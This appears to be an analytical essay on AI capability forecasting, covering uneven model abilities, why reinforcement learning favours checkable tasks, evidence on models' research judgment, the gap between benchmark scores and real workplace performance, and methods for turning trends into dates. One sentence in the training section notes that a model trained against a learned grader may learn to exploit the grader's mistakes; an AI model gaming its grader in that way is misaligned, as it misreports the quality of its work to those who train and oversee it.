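*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Google, tests directly for weaknesses in leading models. Its questions are so easy for people that a wrong answer from one of these models looks absurd. One question shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

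The team kept a question only if at least one of five current models got it wrong in four tries and at least three of four people got it right. It then wrote close variants, for example by changing names or the layout of a picture. The finished test has 544 questions in 136 families of four.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly on each of four tries, for 16 correct answers out of 16. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure. Yet each could get at least one answer right in every family, so none wholly lacked any of the skills.

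If a model had an independent 3% chance of error on each try, it would get 16 out of 16 only about 61% of the time. The real figure is much higher because the errors cluster in a few task families. Someone deploying a model can work around errors that always occur in the same place, but only after finding them. When a model's abilities are uneven, it is hard to guess where the errors will be from how difficult a task looks.

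The test does not show that models are less reliable than people. On the 136 original questions that survived the filtering, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, and all four people were right on only 86. Nobody asked the same person to answer a family 16 times, so there is no human figure to compare with the 85.8%. Most of the human errors were presumably lapses of attention, whereas the models' errors suggest that there is something they have trouble perceiving.

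Kelly and colleagues finished writing the questions in July 2026, and 16 of the 18 models came out after that. Every question had stumped at least one earlier model, but within a few months the best new models were answering nearly all of them correctly. This comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because a question had to stump only one of five earlier models, and those five included a small, cheap one. Even so, the scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that models keep the same elementary weaknesses from year to year.

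Visual perception was the main exception, accounting for 73% of the wrong answers. This is partly because 58% of the questions include images, but extra reasoning time also helped far less with images than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a larger set of 2,876 visual questions that ordinary people can answer reliably, also found consistent weaknesses. A model that misreads a screen will struggle with office software and most physical work, but it may do perfectly well at mathematics and code, which it receives as text.

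Other apparent weaknesses have come from the equipment around the model, as the adapter that raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 to 99.9% showed. The OSWorld paper likewise attributed three-quarters of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Engineers can sometimes fix such a weakness in one release, in which case a smooth extrapolation would underestimate the pace of progress. METR was cautious about blaming mouse clicks, however, because models did about as badly on WebArena, where they could read a web page's code instead of looking at a picture of it.

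### Why training favours work that a program can check

Some of the unevenness follows from how developers train models. Reinforcement learning makes the behaviour in a model's high-scoring attempts more likely. It therefore needs an enormous number of scores, which must be easy to produce and mostly correct.

If a program needs one second to check an attempt at a coding task, it can check a million attempts in 12 days, or in an afternoon on enough machines. An expert who spent ten minutes on each attempt would need about 80 working years. Some work is even harder to grade. For example, nobody knows for months whether a research direction was a good choice, and by then luck has also affected the result. Developers can train a second model to imitate expert ratings and use it as the grader, but the model being trained may then learn to exploit the grader's mistakes.

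The results in METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) match this account. Where progress was easy to verify, such as in rewriting existing software or finding security holes, agents inside AI companies completed projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment and at anticipating an adversary.

Benchmarks have the same bias as the training, since people who build them also want tasks that are cheap to run and score.

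Some forecasters with short timelines accept that the recent pace depends on reinforcement learning. *METR Time Horizons* treats the tenfold yearly growth of the time horizon as a sign of AGI in about three years, but predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of spending on compute. METR's November estimate, which also works out to tenfold growth a year, shows no slowdown yet.

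The larger uncertainty is about transfer, or how much training on checkable tasks improves work that no program can check. A clean experiment would give one of two copies of a model further training on checkable tasks, then have people compare the copies' work on tasks that no program can check. Comparing successive public models is a weaker test of transfer because a newer model usually also has better pretraining, and its developer may have trained it on judgment directly, using expensive human ratings. Such comparisons can still show whether judgment is improving.

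### Evidence on judgment

The November update by Kinniment and colleagues at METR included tasks without clear, fast feedback. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

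The same article also reports that METR rates Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from a best rating of "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This need not conflict with the previous finding, since a design can presumably be competent without being one that METR would want to use. The improvement gives forecasters evidence that a skill without an automatic grader can advance quickly. But two verbal ratings don't establish a trend, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

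Models are also poor at judging which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced AI safety researchers rate research proposals and discuss their disagreements, then kept 92 pairs on which the researchers had confident preferences. Other researchers would agree with the preferred choice an estimated 77% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With only 92 pairs, its score has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the model may have done barely better than chance. These scores measure agreement with researchers' opinions, though, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked.

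Hall and Myers (2026) found something similar in political economy. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* compared models' work with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to pick better questions.

The forecasters' best evidence concerns experimental design. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) was designed to measure a model's research judgment separately from its programming ability. It used eight AI research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model under test could only propose experiments and interpret the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip for training AI.

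Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who worked under the same limits and without AI help in designing experiments. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best human attempt became the baseline. A model's compute multiplier is the computing time the expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the computing time the model needed. If the expert used 40 hours of computing time to reach a score that the model reached with 20, the multiplier is 2.

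Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with an interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and its runs cost about $280 each, compared with $9,100 for the experts. Since December 2025 the best models' multipliers have doubled every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. The skill these multipliers measure looks like the kind that was expected to lag.

When only the quality of the final results is measured against the experts' final scores, however, ignoring how quickly a model got there, performance has doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no acceleration. Both trends can be right, because progress is slow late in a run, and each further small gain may take as much computing time as everything before it. A model that ends slightly ahead of the expert can therefore have passed the expert's final score in half the time. The faster trend is the better guide if AI research is mainly short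 of computing power, and the slower trend is better if research is short of ideas that more experiments of the same kind would not produce.

The problems also had an unusually clear measure of success, which models could consult after each experiment. For four of them, Jaffe and Sherburn tried hiding it:

| Model | Multiplier with the score visible | Multiplier with the score hidden |
|---|---|---|
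| Opus 4.5 | 0.14 | 0.057 |
| Opus 5.0 | 1.12 | 0.54 |

Each model lost at least half of its efficiency when it couldn't see the score. With only four problems, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts could see the score, so the lower figures understate how well the models would compare with people who couldn't.

Hiding the score reduced both models' efficiency by similar proportions, so the newer model was about eight times as efficient as the older one with the score visible and a little over nine times as efficient with it hidden. Forecasters would predict this if hiding the score lowers efficiency but leaves the rate of improvement unchanged. If the efficiency multiplier doubles every three months, halving it sets a model back by only about three months. Two models are too few to establish a rate of improvement, but this comparison is the closest these studies come to a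 controlled test of how much checkability matters, and it favours the forecasters.

Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that developers may not yet be training models directly to choose experiments. If so, the rapid gains would be a by-product of other progress. That would be a substantial case of transfer, although to a skill for which models still received a quick and accurate score in most of the runs.

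None of the 540 classified model submissions contained a structural component new to the literature. Most of the better ones combined known methods. The human submissions contained no inventions either, so this may reflect what someone can attempt in 40 hours on one chip more than a limit peculiar to AI. The strongest human researchers did, however, measure how much results varied by chance and ignore any improvement smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check for such variation.

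TasteVal gave every model a problem that someone had already chosen. Its results, together with those from Baig and colleagues and from Hall and Myers, suggest that models are now good at deciding how to investigate a question but still fairly weak at deciding which questions are worth investigating.

### Whether AI research needs even abilities

Forecasters with the shortest timelines can accept most of this, because their argument depends on AI being good at AI research, not at reading neon signs or managing a hospital ward. TasteVal provides some numbers for this argument. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their faster trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation. It assumes the trend carries over from research on one chip to research on a vastly larger scale.

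Research at one leading company seems to have sped up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

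The answer to the forecasters is that AI research is itself a job with many steps. If AI makes a share *a* of the work instantaneous and the rest takes as long as before, research goes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *a*).

A twofold speed-up requires AI to do half the work, and a tenfold one requires 90%. If choosing problems and judging results make up a fifth of the work and get no faster, research can speed up at most fivefold. That would still be an extraordinary change, so the limit does little to support people who expect a long wait. It does count against forecasts that AI will soon do research without people, because AI would then also have to choose the problems and judge the results, where the evidence of its ability is thinnest.

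METR's twofold figure also rests partly on the ECI, which has risen about twice as fast for Anthropic's models since October 2025 as it did before. Most of the tests behind that index have answers a program can check. AI could therefore be speeding up the development of models that do well on these tests more than it speeds up progress in judgment. The best model has only just reached the borderline at designing evaluations, one of the few judgment skills METR has followed for a year.

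## The gap between test results and real work

Even in software and AI research, where models are strongest, agents do better on tests than in real work. This difference is called the evaluation gap. In April 2026, METR reported early results from MirrorCode, a benchmark on which AI agents completed some coding tasks that would take a person weeks. A month earlier, when researchers at OpenAI gave agents tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents finished only 23% of them without help.

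### What a test leaves out

A benchmark has to run many times, cheaply, and under the same conditions for every model. Real work rarely meets these requirements. Suppose a payment program sometimes charges customers twice. In a test, the model gets a description of the fault and a copy of the code, and hidden tests check whether its repair works. In a company, someone first has to find out which of several complaints share a cause, and nobody has written a test to check the repair. Perhaps only one colleague knows why the code looks so odd, and another team is rewriting the same program.

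Failure in a test also does almost no harm, because the evaluator just records it and resets the machine. At work, a bad repair to the payment program charges more customers twice, so an employer has to pay someone to check the agent's work. Suppose a task takes a person an hour, an agent gets it right half the time, and checking takes 15 minutes. The person spends 15 minutes checking every time and another hour doing the task whenever the agent has failed. That averages 45 minutes, so the agent saves a quarter of the time. If checking took 30 minutes, the agent would save no time.

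METR's researchers knew about these differences from the start. In the original time-horizon paper, Kwa and colleagues rated tasks for "messiness" by counting how many of 16 features of real work each one had, such as surroundings that change while the agent is working. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved on them about as fast as on the tidier ones. Witkin nevertheless argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark's design isn't good enough for a measure that so many people treat as a bellwether. The similar rate of improvement is METR's best answer, but METR measured it only on tasks tidy enough to include in a test.

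### Anson Ho's question about ten-minute jobs

In 2025, when the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, Anson Ho asked in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, an essay for Epoch AI, why so many shorter jobs still needed people. Most emails take less than an hour to write, and models write good ones, yet billions of people were still writing their own. Ho thought some people were underusing AI, but he also gave three reasons related to the systems' abilities.

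A time horizon is specific to the field in which it was measured. Ho cites Tamay Besiroglu's calculation that a similar chart for chess would have given the computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. Nobody could have used that chart to predict when computers would do office work. METR's tasks are mostly software, and by some measures only about 35% of the tasks in the US economy can be done remotely.

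Ho's next reason is reliability. The one-hour horizon was for a 50% success rate, and it fell to about 15 minutes at 80%. Many jobs need 95% or more. METR's human testers also failed often, completing only about half of the hour-long tasks they tried. But many lacked the right expertise or gave up, partly because METR's payment scheme rewarded moving on quickly, so their failures are a poor guide to how often professionals fail at their own jobs.

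The last reason is that real tasks are connected to one another. Ho went through a year's emails and asked why a model couldn't have written the replies. Answering a message about a possible job required knowing whether Ho wanted the job and when Ho was free to talk, and following up on a conversation required knowing what the two people had said. Giving a model access to a calendar is easy, but recording everyone's conversations at work is much harder, and most people would object.

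Bundling also multiplies errors, even when no single step is especially weak. If a job has five independent steps and a model succeeds at each with probability 0.8, it completes the job with probability

0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33.

For an 80% chance of finishing the job, the model would need about 96% on every step. The steps are not independent, and an agent that notices an early mistake can fix it, so 33% is probably too pessimistic. But an agent can't notice a mistake it made because it never heard a relevant conversation.

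The best models' horizons have since grown from an hour to roughly a working week, which makes Ho's question harder to answer. Low reliability is now a less convincing explanation for failure at a ten-minute job, because the best models' 80% horizons on software are probably several hours. Bundling and missing context remain convincing explanations, because a longer horizon on self-contained tasks doesn't give a model information about its user's preferences or colleagues.

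### When people judge the result

Some of the gap appears when a person, rather than a program, grades the work. In August 2025 METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from large open-source projects. The model's code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but none of it was ready for the people who maintain the projects to accept without changes. Even the code that passed lacked documentation, had too few tests of its own or was badly written. METR estimated that fixing these problems would take 20 to 30 minutes, about a third of the time an experienced developer needed for the whole task.

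METR repeated the comparison on a larger scale in March 2026. Maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 fixes written by AI. They would have rejected about half of those that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for the fact that maintainers sometimes reject good human fixes too. METR also found weaker evidence that the share maintainers would accept was rising more slowly than the test scores. The models had only one attempt, though, whereas a human contributor would read the maintainer's comments and try again. About half of the passing fixes would therefore have needed further attention from someone, but some of those could have been made acceptable.

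Other tests use work that people are normally paid for. OpenAI's GDPval consists of tasks from 44 occupations that take an expert about seven hours on average. Professionals compare the model's result with an expert's without knowing which is which. When OpenAI introduced it in September 2025, the best model won or tied in just under 48% of comparisons, and GPT-5.2 reached about 71% that December. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, consists of 240 complete freelance projects, such as animations, games and architectural plans. At its launch in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of them to a standard that a client would have accepted.

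Those scores are about a year old and are a poor guide to the latest models. The difference between the two tests is still informative because both used realistic work graded by people. GDPval gives the model a precise brief and the files it needs, and mostly asks for a single document, spreadsheet or presentation. The freelance projects took people almost 29 hours on average and often required several kinds of file, all good enough to hand over. In late 2025, AI seemed near the level of professionals or nowhere close, depending on how much of the job the test-writer had already done.

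### Trials with software developers

Randomised trials avoid the question of what counts as a realistic test, because they measure how AI use affects people's work. METR ran the best-known one between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster.

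The result surprised almost everyone, but it comes from early-2025 tools that are now several generations old. Joel Becker of METR compared it with the time-horizon results in a talk summarised by AI Engineer, a developer conference. The time-horizon study measures what a model can finish alone, while the other study measures what happens when people use AI in their existing work. A model could become very good at finishing tasks alone without helping its users much, particularly if they already know the code thoroughly.

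METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. This time the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (interval: 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (interval: 15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) warned that these figures were unreliable and probably understated the speedup. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without it.

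A trial can miss a large speedup if developers hold back the tasks on which AI helps most. One participant described avoiding issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. If a developer had one issue like that and nine ordinary two-hour tasks on which AI made no difference, AI would cut the week's work from 38 hours to 20. But if the developer submitted only the nine ordinary tasks, the trial would show no effect. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Some developers ran several agents at once while doing something else, so their recorded times were unreliable.

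METR has since tried other methods. In a survey of 349 technical workers in May 2026, the median respondent thought AI had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2, although METR saw reasons to doubt that the effect was so large. One reason for doubt is that participants in the 2025 trial had badly misjudged their own speed. METR also pointed out that month that AI's uplift, the factor by which it speeds up work, can differ greatly between the tasks people used to do and the tasks they take on because AI has made them easy. A programmer might build a new dashboard 20 times faster with AI than by hand, but if they would never have built it by hand, the company gains only what the dashboard is worth.

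The latest experiment avoids the problem of missing tasks by giving everyone the same one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of working time to make a script for training a language model run faster. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Such a large difference between two models from the same company suggests that recent benchmark gains do help people who use the models for research engineering. It doesn't show how either model compares with using no AI. Success was also measured by the script's running time, and tasks with such easily measured goals favour AI.

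### What OpenAI found inside the company

The best recent evidence on unaided work comes from two instalments of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September and November. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded in researchers' sessions and to estimate how long the work would have taken a person. The success rates and task lengths are therefore a model's estimates, but the tasks are ones that researchers wanted done. The September instalment left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain.

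EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November figures for success without human help:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates varied even more between kinds of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of the time when writing the code that runs finished models for users. Both count as AI research and engineering, so an average over the two describes neither very well.

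Counting only tasks completed without help also sets a stricter standard than counting all successes. In September OpenAI reported that a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months. A colleague who asked one sensible question during a day's work would not usually be considered to have failed. The same standard applies to METR's figures, because its agents never get help, but METR's task descriptions leave much less to ask about.

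People at OpenAI valued the agents despite their modest success rates. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a survey of 101 people at the company in which the median respondent would have traded 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents. The median researcher's daily use in October would have cost $2,400 at public prices. A researcher who can run four agents at once and discard the failures may benefit greatly from a tool that fails half the time. People OpenAI interviewed still complained of "AI slop" and poor research judgment. They credited humans with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they were asked about, but said that OpenAI's Codex agent had helped produce key insights for pretraining GPT-6.2 Astra.

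### Naam's comparison

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) appeared three days after OpenAI's November report. It compares the report's figures, and similar ones from Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon, with horizons estimated from benchmarks, using 80% horizons for both.

For the benchmark side, Naam converted scores on the ECI, Epoch AI's combined index, into METR horizons. This kind of conversion uses models that have both an ECI score and a measured horizon to fit a line relating the score to the logarithm of the horizon, then uses that line to estimate horizons for models with only a score. The best ECI score has been rising by 16.6 points a year, and at METR's latest pace the horizon doubles about 3.3 times a year, so one doubling corresponds to roughly five ECI points. A model ten points ahead of another should therefore have a horizon about four times as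 long.

For the other side of the comparison, Naam estimated how long a task could be before agents inside each company succeeded less than 80% of the time. He found these ratios:

| Benchmark-based estimate | Compared with OpenAI's internal horizon | Compared with Google's internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, converted from its ECI score | 33 times | 41 times |
| Best model on 1 September 2026, converted from ECI | 133 times | 177 times |
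| The original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |

Dividing the best model's estimated horizon of 26.7 hours by 133 and 177 gives internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam concludes that forecasters have been extrapolating from tests that leave out the messiness of real work, but he doesn't blame them, because until recently nobody had published anything better.

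METR's type of curve, fitted to OpenAI's two October figures, gives an answer similar to twelve minutes, even though the agents finish nearly half of all two-to-four-hour tasks. With 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two bands on a logarithmic scale, the curve has a slope of 0.46, a 50% horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. The two horizons are far apart because the curve is flatter than usual for METR, whose slope is typically about 0.6, and the agents fail shorter tasks more often than the length of those tasks alone would suggest.

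The flat curve also means that the size of the gap depends on the required success rate. A working week is about 18 times OpenAI's internal 50% horizon of 2.2 hours. That gap is still very large, but it is only slightly more than half the 33-fold gap Naam reports at 80%.

### The replies to Naam

One reply is that researchers keep changing what they give to agents. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI itself made this point and cautioned that its figures don't isolate changes in capability. As agents improve, researchers may trust them with harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some progress. Or researchers may learn what agents are good at and send them more of it, which would exaggerate the progress. If agents always succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving-code tasks, raising the share of monitoring from a quarter to a half would lift the average from 39% to 52% without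 any improvement in the models. OpenAI did see notable growth in the use of agents for monitoring between January and August, but it also saw researchers delegating higher-level tasks. So the change in delegation makes the trend uncertain, but it doesn't show that Naam has overstated the gap.

The second objection concerns impossible tasks, and it bears directly on his choice of an 80% horizon. A researcher may ask for a speed-up that the hardware doesn't allow, or for a fix to a bug that lies in somebody else's system. METR tries to remove such tasks from its suite, whereas a workplace has no one to filter them out. Suppose agents can't complete a share *q* of the tasks however capable they are. To succeed at 80% overall, they then need a success rate on the remaining tasks of

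0.8 / (1 − *q*).

If *q*, the share of tasks that are impossible, is 15%, a model must succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to score 80% overall. With METR's usual slope of 0.6, it reaches 94% only on tasks about a fifth as long as those on which it reaches 80%, so its measured 80% horizon falls by about four-fifths. The 50% horizon falls by only a third. If *q* is above 20%, the model has no 80% horizon, even if it completes every possible task.

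Impossible tasks could therefore account for a good part of the 33-fold gap and help explain why OpenAI's curve is so flat. Nobody outside the companies knows what *q* is, but it doesn't have to be large to matter. But agents that replaced a team would get impossible requests too. A good engineer reports after 20 minutes that a request can't work, so an agent that spends the afternoon failing at it has shown a real weakness.

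Critics also object that the ECI is the wrong basis for estimating a horizon. It covers a much wider range of skills than METR's tasks, and two models with the same score can differ in how well they handle long projects. But at five points per doubling, the ECI would have to overrate a model by about 25 points, or a year and a half of frontier progress, to produce a 33-fold error. The horizon can also be roughly checked without the ECI. METR's latest tasks gave GPT-6 Astra a 50% horizon of about a working week, and in METR's original paper 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. That puts Astra's 80% horizon at seven to ten hours, close to the 6.6 hours implied by Naam's ratio of 33 and an internal horizon of 12 minutes. Errors in METR's human times wouldn't close much of the gap either, since ErnestScribbler found that they could shift horizons by a factor of about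 2.3.

Anthropic may also be far ahead of both companies. The Rundown AI reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task meant completing most of it from a broad instruction under human supervision. Because this standard allows human help and Claude supplied some of the ratings, nobody can convert the 26% into a horizon. Naam anticipated the possibility of an Anthropic lead and complains that the company hasn't published data as good as OpenAI's. Such a lead could explain why, in his figures, the ratio for the world's best model is 133 while the ratio for OpenAI's own models is 33, but it can't explain the 33, which compares OpenAI's models with their own work.

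Evaluators might also narrow the gap by spending more on each task. If models did markedly worse on tasks that cost more to build and grade, part of the gap would come from flaws in the tests. METR's November tasks on judgment were a step in that direction. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor welcomed them and was not surprised that models did poorly.

None of the replies eliminates the gap. A moderate share of impossible tasks and the stricter standard of working without help could together reduce it to a factor of perhaps five or ten, which is still the difference between a model that can do a day's work and one that can be trusted with an hour or two.

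### Whether the gap is growing

If work inside companies always stayed 33 times behind the benchmarks, the gap would delay a forecast by only about five doublings (log₂ 33), or 18 months at METR's latest pace. Short-timeline forecasters could then accept all of Naam's numbers and move their dates from, say, 2028 to late 2029. A widening gap would be a much bigger problem for them, because the benchmark trend would no longer show how fast useful ability is growing.

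Naam says the gap is widening. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. OpenAI's own figures for March and October allow a rough check over a slightly longer period, using the same curve as before:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
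| Internal 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

At 80%, the figures support Naam. METR's central estimate implies that benchmark horizons almost quadrupled in those seven months, while this internal horizon rose by less than a third, so the gap between them roughly tripled. The comparison assumes that METR's 80% horizons grow as fast as its 50% horizons, as they did in the original paper.

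At 50% the result is much more favourable to the forecasters. The internal horizon grew 2.6 times, and the gap widened only about 1.5 times. If METR's doubling time is 4.9 months, the upper end of its interval, the gap didn't widen at all. These numbers fit fairly well with Greenblatt's impression that the shortfall on internal company tasks is not growing rapidly.

The 80% row is the less trustworthy of the two because it extrapolates from tasks of several hours down to tasks of a few minutes, so a small error in either success rate would change it a lot. Still, Naam's estimate is close to it, and impossible tasks don't easily explain the slow growth. A constant share of impossible tasks would shorten the horizon by the same factor every month, which widens the gap but doesn't slow the growth. To slow the growth, the share would have to be rising, perhaps because researchers give the agents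 vaguer and more ambitious requests as they improve. OpenAI's remarks about higher-level delegation make that plausible, but nobody has measured it.

In the data so far, the gap is large, and it is widening at 80% reliability but widening slowly, if at all, at 50%. The data cover one company and seven months in which the mix of tasks changed. How much the gap matters depends on what a forecaster expects agents to do. An AI company can use agents that succeed half the time, as long as its researchers can discard the failures with little effort, and for that purpose a doubling time of five months is still very fast. At that rate, the internal 50% horizon would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in roughly four years. Replacing the researchers requires agents that nobody has to check. If the 80% horizon really doubled only every 19 months, it would take about 20 years to reach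 2,000 hours.

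## How forecasters turn test results into dates

Forecasters can get a date from a rising curve only after they decide which point on it matters. They also need the last of the four claims, that the trend continues far enough to reach that point.

### Benchmarks plus gaps

Forecasters commonly use a method called "benchmarks plus gaps". Every benchmark leaves things out, so they estimate how long AI will take to learn each of those things.

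An early version tried to date the point at which AI would make algorithms for AI improve five times as fast as they would in a world without post-2024 AI. It assumed that this would take AI that could do nearly all the engineering in AI research and choose experiments at least as well as the median researcher at a leading company. The argument had four steps:

1. Take the closest benchmark and extrapolate its scores to saturation. Here that was RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning engineering problems, with even odds of saturation by the end of 2025.
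2. List what a model that saturates it might still lack. The main gaps were much longer projects, tasks with poor feedback, large codebases, and working far more cheaply or quickly than people.
3. Estimate how long each gap would take to close at the 2024 pace of progress, allow something for unknown gaps, and add the times.
4. Adjust the total for changes in computing power and for AI's own help with research along the way.

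The conclusion was that a large speed-up by the end of 2028 was quite plausible. The times below are invented to show the arithmetic:

| Gap | Months to close (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Longer projects | 12 |
| Poor feedback | 9 |
| Large codebases | 6 |
| Cost and speed | 3 |
| Unknown gaps | 6 |
| Total | 36 |

Thirty-six months from the end of 2025 is the end of 2028. If progress runs 1.5 times as fast as in 2024, the total falls to 24 months and the date moves up to the end of 2027.

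Adding the times assumes that the gaps close one after another, but developers work on all of them at once. If the gaps closed entirely in parallel, only the slowest would matter, and the forecast would be the end of 2026. But a single slow gap can delay the final date. If each of the five independently has a 10% chance of taking years longer than expected, the chance that at least one does is 41%.

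Step 3 affects the forecast date most and has the least data supporting it. Someone who expects AI to stay poor at messy projects can enter ten years for that gap, and little evidence would refute them.

Critics also think the list omits the most important gap, the ability to invent new concepts. RE-Bench problems are fairly straightforward engineering, and faster engineering might not produce ideas as fundamental as those behind large language models. For example, in 1982 the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised belief propagation, a method for reasoning with probabilities. It needs so little calculation that a person could do it by hand, so neither faster computers nor more programmers would obviously have produced it sooner. But Robert Gallager had published essentially the same method in 1962, for correcting errors in transmitted messages. An AI that had read everything might have connected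 the two problems long before people did. The example is therefore stronger evidence against the value of faster engineering than against the value of AI researchers.

### How long a horizon is enough

The AI Futures Project's original model replaced the list of gaps with one number, the METR time horizon that the forecasters thought an Automated Coder would need. They then used the model to estimate when AI companies would have enough effective compute (computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms) to reach that horizon.

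Nobody has measured how long that horizon must be. The AI Futures Project reported that in April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon he required from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4.

A plain extrapolation shows how much each change matters. The best 80% horizon reached three hours in April, and a working year is about 2,000 hours:

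| Required 80% horizon | Doublings needed | Wait at 5.5 months each | Wait at 4 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 11.0 | 60 months | 44 months |
| 1 year | 9.4 | 52 months | 38 months |

Cutting the requirement brings the date forward by six to nine months, and the two changes together by almost two years.

Even the shortest wait in the table ends in mid-2029, a year after Kokotajlo's April median of mid-2028. His model allows the horizon to grow faster than exponentially. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the one-year horizon arrives after about 25 months, in May 2028, and the three-year horizon only two months later. Infinitely many doublings would fit into 40 months. On this assumption, the forecast depends little on the required horizon but heavily on the 10% figure. With 5% instead, the one-year horizon takes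 31 months.

### The turn to uplift

By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this method has "huge weaknesses". It is unclear which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and people disagree strongly about how much faster than exponentially the horizon should grow. The forecasters kept the horizon method but added two others, based on AI companies' revenue and on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

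Uplift became their favourite. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so their simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If uplift is now *u*, an Automated Coder corresponds to *U*, and the doubling time is *D*, the wait is

*D* × log₂((*U* − 1) / (*u* − 1)).

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. These imply log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings, which would take 21 months and end in May 2028.

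The required value now matters much less. The group's full model uses 32 in the median case, and using 32 instead of 20 in the formula adds only three and a half months. The present value matters more. METR's second trial with software developers suggested an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought too low, while Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 in an April survey. The formula gives May 2029 with a present value of 1.2 and September 2027 with 4.

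The doubling time also comes largely from Anthropic's staff, whose reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus one therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to three and a half months because Claude Mythos Preview, one of the models in that period, was above Anthropic's long-run trend on the ECI. This correction relies on a benchmark, although the method was meant to replace one. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly out of deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

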